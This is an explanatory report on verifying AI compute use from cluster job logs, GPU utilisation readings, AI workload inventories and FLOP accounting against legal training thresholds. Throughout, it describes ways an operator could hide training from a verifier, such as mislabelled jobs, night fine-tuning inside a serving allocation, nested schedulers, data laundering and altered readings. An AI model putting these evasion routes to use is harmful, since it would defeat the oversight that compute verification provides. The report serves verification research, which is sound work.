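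## What a job record says about the work inside it

Suppose the invented 1,000-GPU cluster has an entry for every job, and hourly checkpoints would expose any later change to those entries. One entry shows 400 GPUs assigned for 20 days to a job labeled "weather simulation". The record of the GPU assignment is reliable because Slurm made the assignment, but the user wrote the label and Slurm had no way to check it.

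### Observed fields and typed ones

SchedMD's list of accounting fields mixes values from several sources:

| Source of the value | Fields | What a verifier learns about the 400-GPU job |
|---|---|---|
| Slurm's own decisions and clock | Nodes, start, end, allocated resources | Which GPUs it held and for how long |
| The user's login | User, group | Whose account submitted it, though not who was at the keyboard |
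| Measurements during the run | Processor time, memory, disk reads and writes | Roughly how hard it worked the processors and disks |
| The user | Job name, comment, working directory, submission command | Whatever the user chose to call things |

The Workload Characterization Key is the most promising field, but SchedMD defines it as an "arbitrary string" for grouping accounts. In the Cape Town job from the first section, the best clue is the working directory, "OneTrainer", which is also the name of a free program for fine-tuning image generators. The job was probably running that program, but the user could have named the folder anything.

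The measurements can expose a careless lie, such as a supposed 20-day simulation that wrote almost nothing to disk. They are less useful when the lie is plausible, because a weather model and a training run can both read a lot of data and write large files at intervals. A vague job name is weak evidence, since many honest users give their jobs names like "test2".

### One allocation, many workloads

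A job's entry covers everything that happens in its allocation. E2E Networks, a cloud provider with a managed Slurm service, shows customers how to reserve a GPU and open a command line on it. Customers can also hold an allocation for four hours and attach work to it during that time. Slurm creates a step record for work attached with its launch command, but it creates no separate entries for commands typed into an open command line.

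The record of a placeholder job contains even less information about the work inside it. The job starts a small program that fetches tasks from a queue elsewhere and runs them until its time is up. Particle physicists call these pilot jobs and have long used them to spread work across many computing centres. Each centre's log has an entry for the placeholder, while the list of tasks is on the physicists' own server.

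Ray, an open-source framework for running Python programs across many machines, acts as a second scheduler inside a Slurm job. If a user gets 32 nodes from Slurm and starts Ray on all of them, Ray then assigns programs to the GPUs. It could run 50 different programs while Slurm lists only the steps that started Ray. Ray can list its own jobs, but the operator has to save that list separately.

Slurm can also run inside Kubernetes, as it does on CoreWeave's service and with Slinky, similar software from SchedMD that NVIDIA's *Component Catalog* includes. Kubernetes then has records of the pods, but only Slurm has records of the jobs. A verifier needs the records of whichever scheduler assigned the actual tasks, and has to check whether another scheduler runs inside that one.

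### A serving job that trains at night

Suppose the operator runs a chatbot on 256 of the cluster's GPUs, spread over 32 nodes. A serving job has no natural end, so it holds its allocation for all 30 days. The log has one entry for it, named "chat-serving", with a total of 256 × 24 × 30 = 184,320 GPU-hours.

Fewer people use the chatbot at night, so from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. the operator moves the remaining traffic onto half the GPUs and uses the other 128 to fine-tune a model (train an existing model further). Over the month, the fine-tuning uses 128 × 8 × 30 = 30,720 GPU-hours, a sixth of the total in the entry. The entry accurately records that the job served a chatbot and held 256 GPUs, but it doesn't show the training.

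The operator may not have meant to hide anything. Using spare capacity at night is sensible, and an engineer might not think of it as a separate job.

Whether Slurm has any trace of the training depends on how the engineer starts it. If the engineer uses Slurm's launch command, Slurm records each night's training as a step of eight hours on 16 nodes. The verifier has to ask for the steps, because the reporting command can list allocations without them. If the engineer starts the training through Ray or another program already running in the job, Slurm adds no step. The measured fields would not help much either, because Slurm keeps totals, averages and maxima for each step, and a month-long step has one set of figures for all its days and nights.

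How much this matters depends on the rule the verifier is enforcing. Suppose each GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 at 16-bit precision. The night runs would then total about 4.4 × 10²² FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual measure of training compute). By a common rule of thumb, that is enough to train a seven-billion-parameter model from scratch on a trillion tokens (word fragments). It is also less than half a percent of 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

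Reinforcement learning makes the label "serving" even less clear, because the model has to generate many answers to learn from, which is the same sort of work as serving a chatbot. GPUs labeled "serving" could be used at night to generate answers for a training run in another building. The parties would have to agree beforehand whether that counts as training.

### Adding detail to the record

Slurm records the command that submitted each job, and will also save the whole batch script and its environment settings if the operator turns on two options. E2E Networks' sample script for an eight-GPU training job gives the container image, a program called train.py, the location of the dataset and a folder for model checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model. Another sample lists the learning rates and batch sizes for 16 trial runs. Scripts like these are far more useful than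 a job name, but the first gives only the name of train.py, not the code in it, which somebody could change later.

Container images, which package a program with the software it needs, have a similar problem. Users often refer to an image by a tag such as "latest", and NVIDIA's *Validating GPU Platforms with Runtime AI Inventory* (2026) warns that two nodes can run different code under the same tag. Recording a digest, a hash of the image's contents, removes that ambiguity, but the digest may not cover the most important program. In E2E Networks' example, the image contains the general-purpose AI toolkit PyTorch, while train.py is in a shared folder outside the image. The record would also need a version identifier for train.py.

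Hashes of model checkpoints can link jobs. If one job ends with a certain checkpoint and another starts from it, the matching hashes show that both belong to the same training run. Scher and Thiergart recommend assuming that one actor may be coordinating workloads that look unrelated, split up in sequence or in parallel. If an operator divided the night runs among several project names, a verifier could use matching hashes to link them.

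A hash takes only 32 bytes, but the verifier can't test it without the model checkpoint. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a checkpoint from which training can resume takes up about a terabyte, so keeping 100 of them is expensive. A hash also identifies only exact copies, so it no longer matches if someone changes a single number in the model.

A dishonest operator can falsify all these details, because its own software writes them. But faking a record with code, input data and output hashes is harder than labelling a training run "weather", because the fake record has to hold up when a verifier re-runs part of the job.

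### An inventory of AI workloads

In July 2026 Google released k8s-aibom, a tool that tries to identify the AI software on a Kubernetes cluster. For each workload it recognises, it produces an "AI bill of materials" listing models, frameworks and container images. Messenger (2026), in *Securing the AI supply chain on GKE*, says it looks for patterns in image names, environment variables and command-line arguments. In November NVIDIA added the tool to AI Cluster Runtime, its software for setting up GPU clusters. Most of what follows is therefore the two companies' account of their own products.

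AI Cluster Runtime generates a bundle of deployment files for setting up a cluster, but application teams define and change their workloads independently. NVIDIA's reason for the addition is that the bundle "alone cannot establish which workload artifacts are running on each node".

The inventory has gaps too. The tool writes records only for namespaces (named sections of a Kubernetes cluster) that an administrator has labelled, and NVIDIA's software never adds the label. Even there, it covers only certain kinds of workload, and only if they show a sign of AI that it recognises. An empty list could mean that there was no AI, that nobody added the label, or that the tool didn't recognise the program. Only two of NVIDIA's standard configurations include the tool by default, and both are for serving models, so an operator setting up a training cluster has to add it.

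Kubernetes deletes a workload's record when someone deletes the workload, so a verifier who arrives at the end of the month may find no record of a run that finished on day 12. The operator can prevent this by copying records to outside storage. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Adds AI Workload Inventories to Two H100 Kubernetes Recipes* (2026) adds that the inventory tool may write an entry before the program starts, and that the entry does not show that the program ran successfully.

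Each finding has a confidence label. "Declared" means that somebody named the model in the workload's configuration, "inferred" means that the tool matched a pattern, and "unresolved" means that the tool detected AI but couldn't identify the model. Messenger claims that these labels create an "unassailable chain of trust". That is much too strong for a verifier who doubts the operator, because the "declared" label comes from what somebody typed, and a user could store a new model under an old model's name.

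On the 256 serving GPUs, the inventory would probably list the chatbot correctly and miss the fine-tuning. Messenger explains that identical cluster inputs always produce identical records. If an engineer starts a training program inside a running container, Kubernetes' description of the workload does not change, so presumably the record would not either. Slurm jobs running inside Kubernetes pods would presumably be missing for the same reason.

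The tool is better suited to the purpose Google gives for it, finding AI services that developers set up without telling their security team, because those developers usually aren't trying to disguise anything. NVIDIA cites tests of the load the tool puts on a cluster, about four requests a minute on nodes without GPUs, but those figures don't measure how many AI workloads it misses.

### Matching the record to the question

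How much detail a verifier needs depends on what it wants to know.

| Question | Record needed | What the "chat-serving" entry shows |
|---|---|---|
| Was this cluster busy? | Allocated GPU-hours, plus evidence that the GPUs were working | 256 GPUs reserved all month |
| How much training took place? | The type, size and duration of every workload inside each allocation | None, when the true figure is 30,720 GPU-hours |
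| Was this model trained here? | Code versions, data and checkpoint hashes, linked across jobs | Nothing useful |

The first question doesn't require job names at all.

An upper limit is often enough to answer the second question, and it requires much less detail. If the verifier counts all 184,320 GPU-hours as training at the speed assumed above, the result is about 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is under 3% of the 10²⁵ threshold. The operator could show that this job alone stayed below the threshold without revealing anything about what it did. For 100,000 GPUs over the same month, the upper limit is about 10²⁶ FLOP, so the operator would need to show what the GPUs were doing.

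*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats distinguishing training from other work as a separate layer on top of cloud providers' usage and billing records. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) attempts to make this distinction using readings from the GPUs, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* attempts it using the current the GPUs draw.

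The third question is much easier to answer with "yes" than with "no". The operator needs detailed records of only one chain of jobs to show that a model was trained on the cluster, but showing that it wasn't requires enough detail about every sizeable workload to rule each one out.

### What detailed records give away

Operators have good reasons to withhold the most detailed records. A saved launch script can reveal the dataset, the training settings and the size of an experiment. A year of such scripts would show a competitor which ideas failed and which worked. Under an international agreement, the verifier may represent a rival state. A cloud company's logs also contain its customers' secrets, which it may have promised to protect. Scripts can also contain passwords, although E2E Networks tells users not to include them.

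Collecting job details creates risks even if nobody shares them. The labels in k8s-aibom limit which workloads get a record, but NVIDIA says the tool reads workload specifications across the whole cluster, including command arguments and environment settings. That information stays in the cluster by default. A verifier that gathered such records from several AI companies would be an obvious target for spies.

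A better arrangement is for the operator to keep the detailed records, protected by hourly checkpoints, and for the verifier to inspect a few of them on the operator's premises. If the verifier chooses at random in proportion to GPU-hours, the operator can't easily keep a large job out of the sample. The "chat-serving" entry accounts for 30% of the 612,000 allocated GPU-hours, so ten picks would have about a 97% chance of including it. The verifier would still have to find the training inside it, and could easily miss it if the operator had recorded only the serving.

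*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes disclosing even less, using secure hardware that would issue a receipt for each workload. An operator that runs only simulations could combine a month of receipts into a single statement that its chips had done no AI work. If the hardware were available and the verifier trusted it, the operator could support the label "weather simulation" without showing anyone its code.

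## Reserved accelerator time and actual accelerator use

The "chat-serving" job reserved 256 GPUs for 30 days, so Slurm recorded 184,320 GPU-hours for it. The total would have been the same if nobody had sent the chatbot a message. Actual GPU use has to be measured separately, and the common ways of measuring it can differ a hundredfold on the same GPU at the same moment.

### Four measures of one chip

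Nvidia's A100 has 108 compute units, called streaming multiprocessors. Suppose a researcher reserves one A100 for ten hours. The job spends four hours preparing data on the node's CPU, then six hours training a model. During training, half of the compute units are busy on average, and the chip does useful arithmetic at a fifth of its top speed.

| Measure | What it counts | Average over the ten hours |
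|---|---|---|
| Allocated time | Time for which the scheduler reserved the GPU | 100% |
| Time with a program active | Time in which anything at all runs on the GPU or copies data; nvidia-smi, Nvidia's standard monitoring command, calls this utilisation | 60% |
| Compute units active | Average share of the 108 units that are busy; DCGM, Nvidia's monitoring software for data centres, calls this SM activity | 30% |
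| Share of peak arithmetic | Operations the model needed, divided by what the chip could have done at top speed; engineers call this model FLOP utilisation, or MFU | 12% |

The accounting record includes the ten hours. Calculating the second and third measures requires readings from the GPU, and MFU also requires the size of the model and how much data it processed.

A program running on one of an A100's compute units can read as 100% utilisation in nvidia-smi, although it occupies less than 1% of the chip. People often quote the nvidia-smi figure as if it showed how full a GPU is. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) tested this in *Plenty of Room in the Middle* by running an endless loop on a varying number of compute units. The loop's MFU would be zero, since it does no arithmetic for any model.

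A verifier can't rule out a second workload on the same GPU from the utilization figure in nvidia-smi. Nvidia's Multi-Process Service lets separate programs run on one GPU at once. If a declared job kept one of the GPU's 108 compute units busy, nvidia-smi would read 100% whether or not a hidden program was using the other 107. The verifier would need a reading of the compute units to tell the two cases apart.

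Google uses a different breakdown for its TPUs, the accelerators it designs itself. In *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary utilisation figures miss too much. They multiply three shares instead: how often a program has all the chips it needs, how often it makes progress once it has them, and how close it then comes to the best speed the hardware allows. With invented values of 90%, 80% and 50%, the product is 36%. The first share accounts for the fact that a large job can't start until every chip it requested is available. The second falls when a program spends time starting up or saving checkpoints, which a job record counts like any other time.

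### What university clusters measured

Three studies from 2026 measured GPU use on university clusters. Sheinberg and colleagues took readings ten times a second and analysed ten days from fall 2024, when 150 people in 12 departments submitted 7,399 jobs. For *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues took readings every second for 31 days in February and March 2026. For *DeepShare*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues collected a week of readings before designing a new scheduler.

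| Study | GPUs | Averaged over | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheinberg and colleagues | 319 | The whole cluster | 29% compute utilisation |
| Lei and colleagues | 756 | Time allocated to jobs of two hours or more | Active 61%; program loaded but idle 15%; no program loaded 24% |
| Wang and colleagues | 219 | The whole cluster | 19.8% compute utilisation |

The 61% leaves out GPUs that no job had reserved and relies on a generous definition of "active", so it doesn't show that the second cluster was used twice as heavily as the first. Lei and colleagues call a GPU idle only if, for at least five seconds, its compute and memory readings all stay below 5% and it moves less than a gigabyte of data a second. A GPU that ran at 6% all day would count as active the whole time, but would contribute only 6% to an average of compute units.

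Half of the jobs that Sheinberg and colleagues studied used less than 5% of the compute units on average. This figure overstates the problem, because about a quarter of the jobs lasted less than ten minutes and hardly affect total accelerator time. Longer jobs did only a little better. Among single-GPU jobs of more than eight hours, a third averaged over 50%.

About 18% of the jobs never used their GPUs. Most of these ended within a minute, and some users had probably requested a GPU by accident. The fully idle jobs took only 2.82% of reserved GPU-time, mostly in a few jobs that lasted more than eight hours. In the invented 1,000-GPU cluster, 2.82% of the 612,000 allocated GPU-hours would be about 17,000, or 24 GPUs idle for the month. A verifier who looked only for fully idle jobs would miss most of the unused time, which comes from jobs that use only part of a GPU or use it intermittently.

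GPUs can sit idle even when people are waiting to use them. On the cluster with 29% utilisation, the median wait was nearly two hours for a single GPU and two days for several. Wang and colleagues attribute some of the idle time to fixed monthly quotas. Research groups used up their quotas in bursts during the day, and the GPUs they had reserved then sat idle until the next busy period while other people's jobs queued. Low utilisation is common and has many ordinary causes, so it is very weak evidence of anything improper.

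Lei and colleagues found that once a program was on the GPU, jobs serving models to users were idle 61% of the time, compared with 13% for training jobs. A serving job has to keep its model loaded between requests. The median idle period was nine seconds, but one in a hundred lasted about 14 minutes or more.

### Company fleets

The largest public data set comes from Alibaba. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) describes six months on a cluster of 155,410 GPUs that 81 of the company's departments shared. High-priority jobs held 68% of the GPUs on average. Alibaba gave many of the remaining GPUs to cheaper "spot" jobs, which it can interrupt at any time, raising the allocated share to 93%.

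Online inference tasks, which serve live requests, made up more than half of that cluster's workload, and the median one used 6% of its GPU's compute capacity, though a job log would show the cluster as almost full. The median was 26% for tasks running Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, and below 3% for tasks running BERT, a much older language model. Training tasks had the highest use.

Even these figures may be too high. Li and colleagues call their measure "SM utilization", but the cluster collects its readings through tools such as NVML, the library behind nvidia-smi. If the readings are like those nvidia-smi reports, they measure how often the GPU was running anything, and the share of its compute units in use was even lower.

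The departments told the researchers that they reserve so much to leave room for daily traffic peaks, failures elsewhere and special events. High-priority users can put GPUs they don't currently need on standby so spot jobs can use them, and this standby capacity reached as much as 10,000 GPU-hours around midnight.

Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, examined 40 million execution records from the same trace and found that in 52.70% of them the program never became ready to run, although its machine had enough GPUs. Each record counts equally, whether a start failed after a minute or a program held eight GPUs for a month, so the figure doesn't mean that half of Alibaba's GPU-hours were wasted.

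Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ModelLess*, studied about 1,000 little-used model services at Ant Group, the Chinese payments company. The services held about 4,000 GPUs in total, and around 3,000 of those belonged to services that received no valid requests in either of the two weeks studied. The company kept the services running in case it needed to return to an older version or test something later. Their GPUs still showed some activity because automatic health checks sent them test requests. The team chose these services for their low traffic, so the proportion can't be applied to Ant Group's GPUs in general, but the study shows that a log can list thousands of GPUs as allocated to services that nobody is using.

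### A cluster used only for training

None of the clusters described so far was built for one large training run. Li and colleagues say that Alibaba normally trains its largest models from scratch on separate, dedicated clusters, which their data do not cover. A verifier would care most about these dedicated clusters, where the gap between reserved and busy time is probably much smaller.

The best evidence comes from SAKURAONE, a Japanese cluster with 800 H100 GPUs. Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026), in *SAKURAONE*, report on several months in which a single project had the machine to itself. The project adapted two existing language models of about 70 billion parameters to medical use. Utilisation depended heavily on the size of the job:

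| Nodes in the job (8 GPUs each) | Median GPU utilisation | Share of reserved time below 20% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.4% | 69.2% |
| 2 | 17.7% | 75.9% |
| 17–32 | 98.4% | 1.1% |

Jobs on 3 to 16 nodes fell in between, with medians from 42.0% to 92.2%. The small jobs mostly prepared data or tested models, which often leaves the GPU idle while a processor or disk works. They hardly affected the total, since single-node jobs accounted for under 2% of GPU-time despite being 77% of all jobs. Jobs on 17 or more nodes accounted for 73% of GPU-time, so most of the time reserved on this cluster went to jobs that kept their GPUs busy for nearly all of it.

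Even when GPUs are busy, they run well below their peak arithmetic rate. On the same machine, Konishi and colleagues ran a standard benchmark that trains a 175-billion-parameter model the size of GPT-3. Training reached 38.3% of peak arithmetic throughput (MFU) on 256 GPUs, 41.2% on 512 and 35.9% on 768. One GPU they profiled during the 256-GPU run spent 81.7% of its time computing, 16.4% communicating with other GPUs and 1.9% idle. If that GPU was typical, the GPUs in that run averaged about 47% of peak while computing. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because compute units have to wait for data from memory and many training steps can't use the chip's fastest circuits.

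An MFU figure also depends on the peak throughput used to calculate it. The benchmark figures use 1,979 trillion operations a second, the H100's limit for 8-bit numbers. The limit for 16-bit numbers is half that, and using it would raise the 512-GPU run's MFU to 82%. To convert recorded hours into an amount of computation, a verifier has to know which precision the job used.

Other programs mostly can't use the share of peak arithmetic throughput that a training run doesn't reach. A second program on the same GPUs would compete with the first for memory and compute units, and the slowdown might reveal it. One exception is a 16-GPU job, probably AI training, that Sheinberg and colleagues recorded. For 12 hours, it left its GPUs idle for about one second in every seven while it waited for the network. They think a scheduler could fit other work into such pauses. A cluster with a faster network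 would have fewer of them.

In the Japanese project's records, jobs that users cancelled accounted for 73.5% of GPU-time, so a verifier who ignored them as false starts would have missed most of the computing. The team set a generous limit on each run, monitored it, and stopped it once it had learned enough or was no longer making progress.

### Activity without a job record

The utilisation studies compare what recorded jobs reserved with what they used. None of them checks whether any GPUs were busy when the scheduler had no job on them, which is what a verifier would most like to know.

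Lei and colleagues came close to being able to detect unlogged runs, because they had readings from each GPU every second and Slurm's record of who had been allocated it. They matched the two by time and discarded any reading that they could not reliably tie to a job. They also let users opt out of having data about their jobs collected. Both choices make sense in a study of energy waste, but the first would discard the readings from an unlogged training run.

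Their energy total doesn't settle the question either. They attribute 93% of the GPUs' energy to users' jobs and the remaining 7% to GPUs that were unallocated or had no program loaded. They made this split with a method designed to assign activity to known jobs, so it isn't evidence that there was no other activity. Energy is also a rough measure of how much a GPU was used. In one job, an L40S GPU drew about 110 watts while its program was loaded but idle, and about 35 watts once the program had ended.

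An unlogged program also cannot be detected from an average over a whole cluster. If somebody had run one on the cluster with 29% utilisation, the 29% would include its activity without showing it separately.

Matching GPU activity to jobs requires a precise record of which job held which GPU. Sheinberg and colleagues ran their monitor for several months but had this record only for the last ten days, so they analysed only those days. Without it, a verifier who knows that a job had four of a node's eight GPUs can't tell whether a fifth busy GPU is a problem or whether the job had different GPUs from the ones the verifier assumed.

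Gaps can also come from faults in record-keeping. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Li, 2026), a study of how far AI data centres could cut their power use on request, tried to match two sets of records in the Alibaba trace: one of when programs ran and one of how long they had waited to start. Only 47.1% of the runs had a match, covering 58.8% of GPU-hours. Coverage jumped around day 108 of 185, and from day 110 onwards all but about 109 GPU-hours out of 252 million matched. Li treats the earlier gap as missing data, and there is no reason to suspect anything else. A verifier who treated every unmatched hour as suspicious would have had to investigate 41% of the GPU-hours in the trace.

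A study designed for verification would keep the readings that Lei and colleagues discarded, and list every period in which a GPU was busy while the scheduler listed it as free. Many entries would have innocent explanations, such as a repair test. The list would also miss any extra work that ran inside a job's allocation, because the scheduler lists those GPUs as allocated.

### Spare time inside the allocated hours

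The 612,000 allocated GPU-hours looked like the best-documented part of the invented cluster's month. Suppose the cluster's jobs used their GPUs as the long jobs did in the study by Lei and colleagues.

| State of the allocated GPUs | GPU-hours | Equivalent running all month |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 373,320 | about 518 GPUs |
| Program loaded but idle | 91,800 | about 128 GPUs |
| No program loaded | 146,880 | 204 GPUs |

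The two idle lines total 238,680 GPU-hours, more than twice the 108,000 that the log lists as idle or under repair. There would therefore be more room to hide a workload in the allocated hours.

If the cluster ran only large training jobs like those on SAKURAONE, with 1.1% of reserved time at low utilisation, the spare time would come to about 6,700 GPU-hours, the equivalent of nine GPUs for the month. A verifier therefore needs usage readings for each large job, because an average for the whole cluster could mix these jobs with other kinds.

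Allocated hours put an upper limit on what the recorded jobs used, as long as the operator has turned on the setting that confines each job to its own GPUs. A verifier who only needs an upper limit can then assume that every allocated GPU was fully used. The allocated total is a poor estimate of actual use, however. It would be nearly right for SAKURAONE's large jobs but, judging by the median, more than ten times too high for Alibaba's online inference.

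Whether other work can use the spare time depends on how quickly a GPU can be reassigned. Shi and colleagues analysed a week of real request times for Ant Group services on 1,100 GPUs. They calculated that if each service had given up its GPUs after 60 seconds without a request, other work could have used 38% of the GPU time, equal to 417 GPUs running around the clock. They describe this as an idealised upper limit because it assumes unlimited demand for the freed GPUs and ignores practical obstacles such as how a model is spread over several GPUs.

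The result also depends on switching the GPU between workloads quickly. The team's system, ModelLess, moves an idle model from the GPU to the server's main memory, which takes about a second for one large model. Bringing that model back takes about four seconds, while starting it from scratch takes more than four minutes. With a four-minute recovery, other work could use the GPU only about 8% of the time, because users of the original service would otherwise wait too long for their answers.

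ModelLess lends GPUs and tracks which model is using each one. But an operator could use the same technique to run a second workload inside a serving job, and Slurm's record would still list only "chat-serving". One intended use of the lent GPUs is generating answers for reinforcement learning, although Shi and colleagues have not yet tested that use end to end.

Borrowed GPU time suits generating answers in batches much better than large training runs. Under the 60-second rule, the owner would reclaim each GPU about 99 times a day to serve requests. Half of the borrowed periods would last about a minute or less, though periods of more than an hour would make up 59% of the borrowed time. Batch generation can tolerate these interruptions because the system can pause a request and resume it later. A large training run needs hundreds of GPUs at the same time, so it would stop whenever one of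 them went back to its owner. An operator that controls the chatbot's traffic could avoid the interruptions by moving all the requests onto half of the GPUs overnight, as in the fine-tuning example.

Usage readings would make that kind of hidden training harder to explain. If the GPUs assigned to a chatbot are busiest at 3 a.m., when hardly anyone is using it, the verifier has reason to ask why. But this check depends on the operator handing over honest readings, and the operator could alter them because it collects them with its own software on nodes where it has root access.

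## Adding up recorded hours against the cluster's capacity

Even if the verifier accepts the operator's job records and usage readings, some GPU time will still be unexplained, and the verifier has to decide whether it is enough for the training run it is worried about. Baker and colleagues note that earlier work used the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much computing a cloud customer had consumed. Their version compares the total computing the chips did with the total that the declared work explains. If the totals nearly match, too little is left over for a large undeclared run.

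### The argument, premise by premise

1. **The verifier knows how much the chips could have done.** Baker and colleagues would count active chip-hours with electricity meters on each server's power supply, protected by tamper-evident packaging and cameras. Peak speed matters too. A chip maker in the operator's own country might understate it, so the verifier may have to compare the chips with known ones, or take samples apart and scan their circuits.

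2. **The declared work really took place.** The verifier can re-run samples of it, but only in a data centre that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". An operator could also try to fool the re-run with a program that loads a finished result hidden in its training data.

3. **The verifier can tell how much chip time that work needed.** Baker and colleagues put the share of peak speed that AI workloads reach anywhere from below 1% to around 90%. An operator could also pad a program with pointless instructions so that it seems to explain more time than it needed.

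4. **The declared work fills nearly all the capacity.** Honest operators may fail here, because GPUs break down and wait for work.

5. **The remainder is too small for the forbidden run.** This can be true of one cluster in one month and false of ten clusters over a year.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes receipts that would each record how many operations a chip contributed to a result, which would make much of this estimating unnecessary. The secure hardware that issues the receipts could also certify that a chip was idle or offline, which a Slurm log can't do.

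An operator can keep some training out of the count by doing it elsewhere and feeding in the results as ordinary outside data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls this FLOP "laundering" and suggests logging the amount and hash of all data that enters the cluster. A FLOP log covering a million separate sources would take up about 30 megabytes. But nobody can tell from a hash how much computing went into the data, so somebody would still have to check where the data came from.

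### From GPU-hours to FLOP

Limits on training count operations, while job records count time. The conversion is:

FLOP = number of GPUs × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, where it is called the hardware-based approach. If the number of GPUs changes during training, the company calculates each period separately and adds up the results. The formula needs these records:

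| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Number of GPUs | The allocation of every job that contributed to the model |
| Seconds | The start and end times of those jobs |
| Peak speed | The GPU model and the number format the job used |
| Utilisation | Readings from the GPUs, or the model's size and the amount of data it processed |

A good Slurm database supplies the first two and part of the third. It doesn't record the utilisation the formula needs or which jobs contributed to which model.

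One of the Commission's examples is an unnamed language model that took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. At 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The hours come from the model's published description, but the 50% is an assumption. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so if the other inputs are exact, the estimate would still be acceptable with a true utilisation anywhere from 35% to 65%.

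Companies may instead calculate the number of operations from the model, without using scheduler records. For many large language models, the total is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A verifier could not add up either method's figures across a cluster. The Commission's count includes the computing used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples the company threw away. It leaves out safety evaluations, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, which all take up GPU time. An operator could therefore report every model correctly and still leave much of its cluster's GPU time unexplained.

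### The thresholds in law

Providers can contest the EU's presumption that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate models as posing systemic risk based on other criteria (European Commission, *Article 51*).

LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the 10²⁵ threshold among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests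 for information* reports that the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

Each of these laws imposes duties on the developer of a run above its threshold but doesn't ban the run, so nobody has to prove that a run did not happen. Someone would have to prove this under the kind of agreement Scher and Thiergart describe, which forbids runs above a limit. The legal thresholds still give examples of how large such a limit might be.

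### How small the remainder has to be

A GPU with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly that of an H100 at 16-bit precision, performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour at an assumed 40% utilisation.

In the invented 1,000-GPU cluster, 108,000 GPU-hours fell outside any job. Those hours would allow about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is close to the Commission's estimate for training a small but real model, with 2.6 billion parameters, on ten trillion tokens. The whole cluster could perform only about 10²⁴ FLOP in the month, so a 10²⁵ FLOP run would need every GPU for nearly ten months. A verifier who is sure of the GPU count can rule out such a run within the month without opening the job log.

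A cluster of 100,000 such GPUs has 876 million GPU-hours in a year. A 10²⁶ FLOP run needs about 69 million of them, or 8% of capacity, and a 10²⁵ FLOP run needs 0.8%. To rule out an unrecorded run of either size, the hours left unaccounted for must be less than that run's share of capacity.

Suppose the large cluster's year divides up in the same proportions as the small cluster's month:

| Time the verifier treats as unexplained | Share of capacity | GPU-hours | FLOP it would allow |
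|---|---|---|---|
| Outside any job | 15% | 131 million | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |
| The same, plus idle time inside jobs at the rate of SAKURAONE's largest jobs | 16% | 140 million | 2.0 × 10²⁶ |
| The same, plus idle time inside jobs at the rate Lei and colleagues measured | 48% | 422 million | 6.1 × 10²⁶ |

Every row leaves room for a 10²⁶ run. The last row overstates the danger, because much of the idle time inside jobs comes in gaps too short for training. But an accurate log alone isn't enough for the operator to pass this test. The operator would also have to document the repairs and show that the idle GPUs really were idle. Scher and Thiergart point out that a chip without power can't take part in a violation, so switching idle GPUs off would account for their time, though they would no longer be ready for use.

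The 10²⁵ limit is harder still. Even if jobs like SAKURAONE's largest ones filled the cluster all year, they would spend about 9.6 million GPU-hours (1.1% of their time) at low utilisation, which is more than the 6.9 million a 10²⁵ run needs.

### How many hours a declared run explains

Once the verifier has confirmed a declared run, it must decide how many GPU-hours to credit the operator for it. In the simplest of Baker and colleagues' three methods, the verifier assumes that the operator worked efficiently. It divides the number of operations the model needed by the product of the chip's peak speed and the best utilisation an operator could realistically reach.

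For a confirmed run of 10²⁵ FLOP on the same GPUs, a wrong guess about utilisation has these effects:

| Verifier assumes | Operator achieved | Hours credited | Hours used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 5.6 million | 6.9 million | An honest operator can't explain 1.4 million hours |
| 40% | 50% | 6.9 million | 5.6 million | A dishonest operator has 1.4 million hours to spare |

The spare hours in the second case would allow another 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of the declared run. Baker and colleagues therefore prefer to assume a high efficiency, and accept that this will sometimes raise a false alarm. The verifier could limit false alarms by helping operators reach that efficiency. Baker and colleagues note that training runs commonly reach about 50% already.

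Another method compares operations instead of hours. The verifier estimates from physical measurements how many operations the chips performed, then subtracts those the declared work required. This is difficult because chips often do the same calculation twice.

Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so many programs discard some and calculate them again. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that declares 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. That difference is on the high side, since the forward pass usually accounts for about a third of a step and repeating all of it once would add only a third. Even then, the chips would have performed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP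 more than the operator declared.

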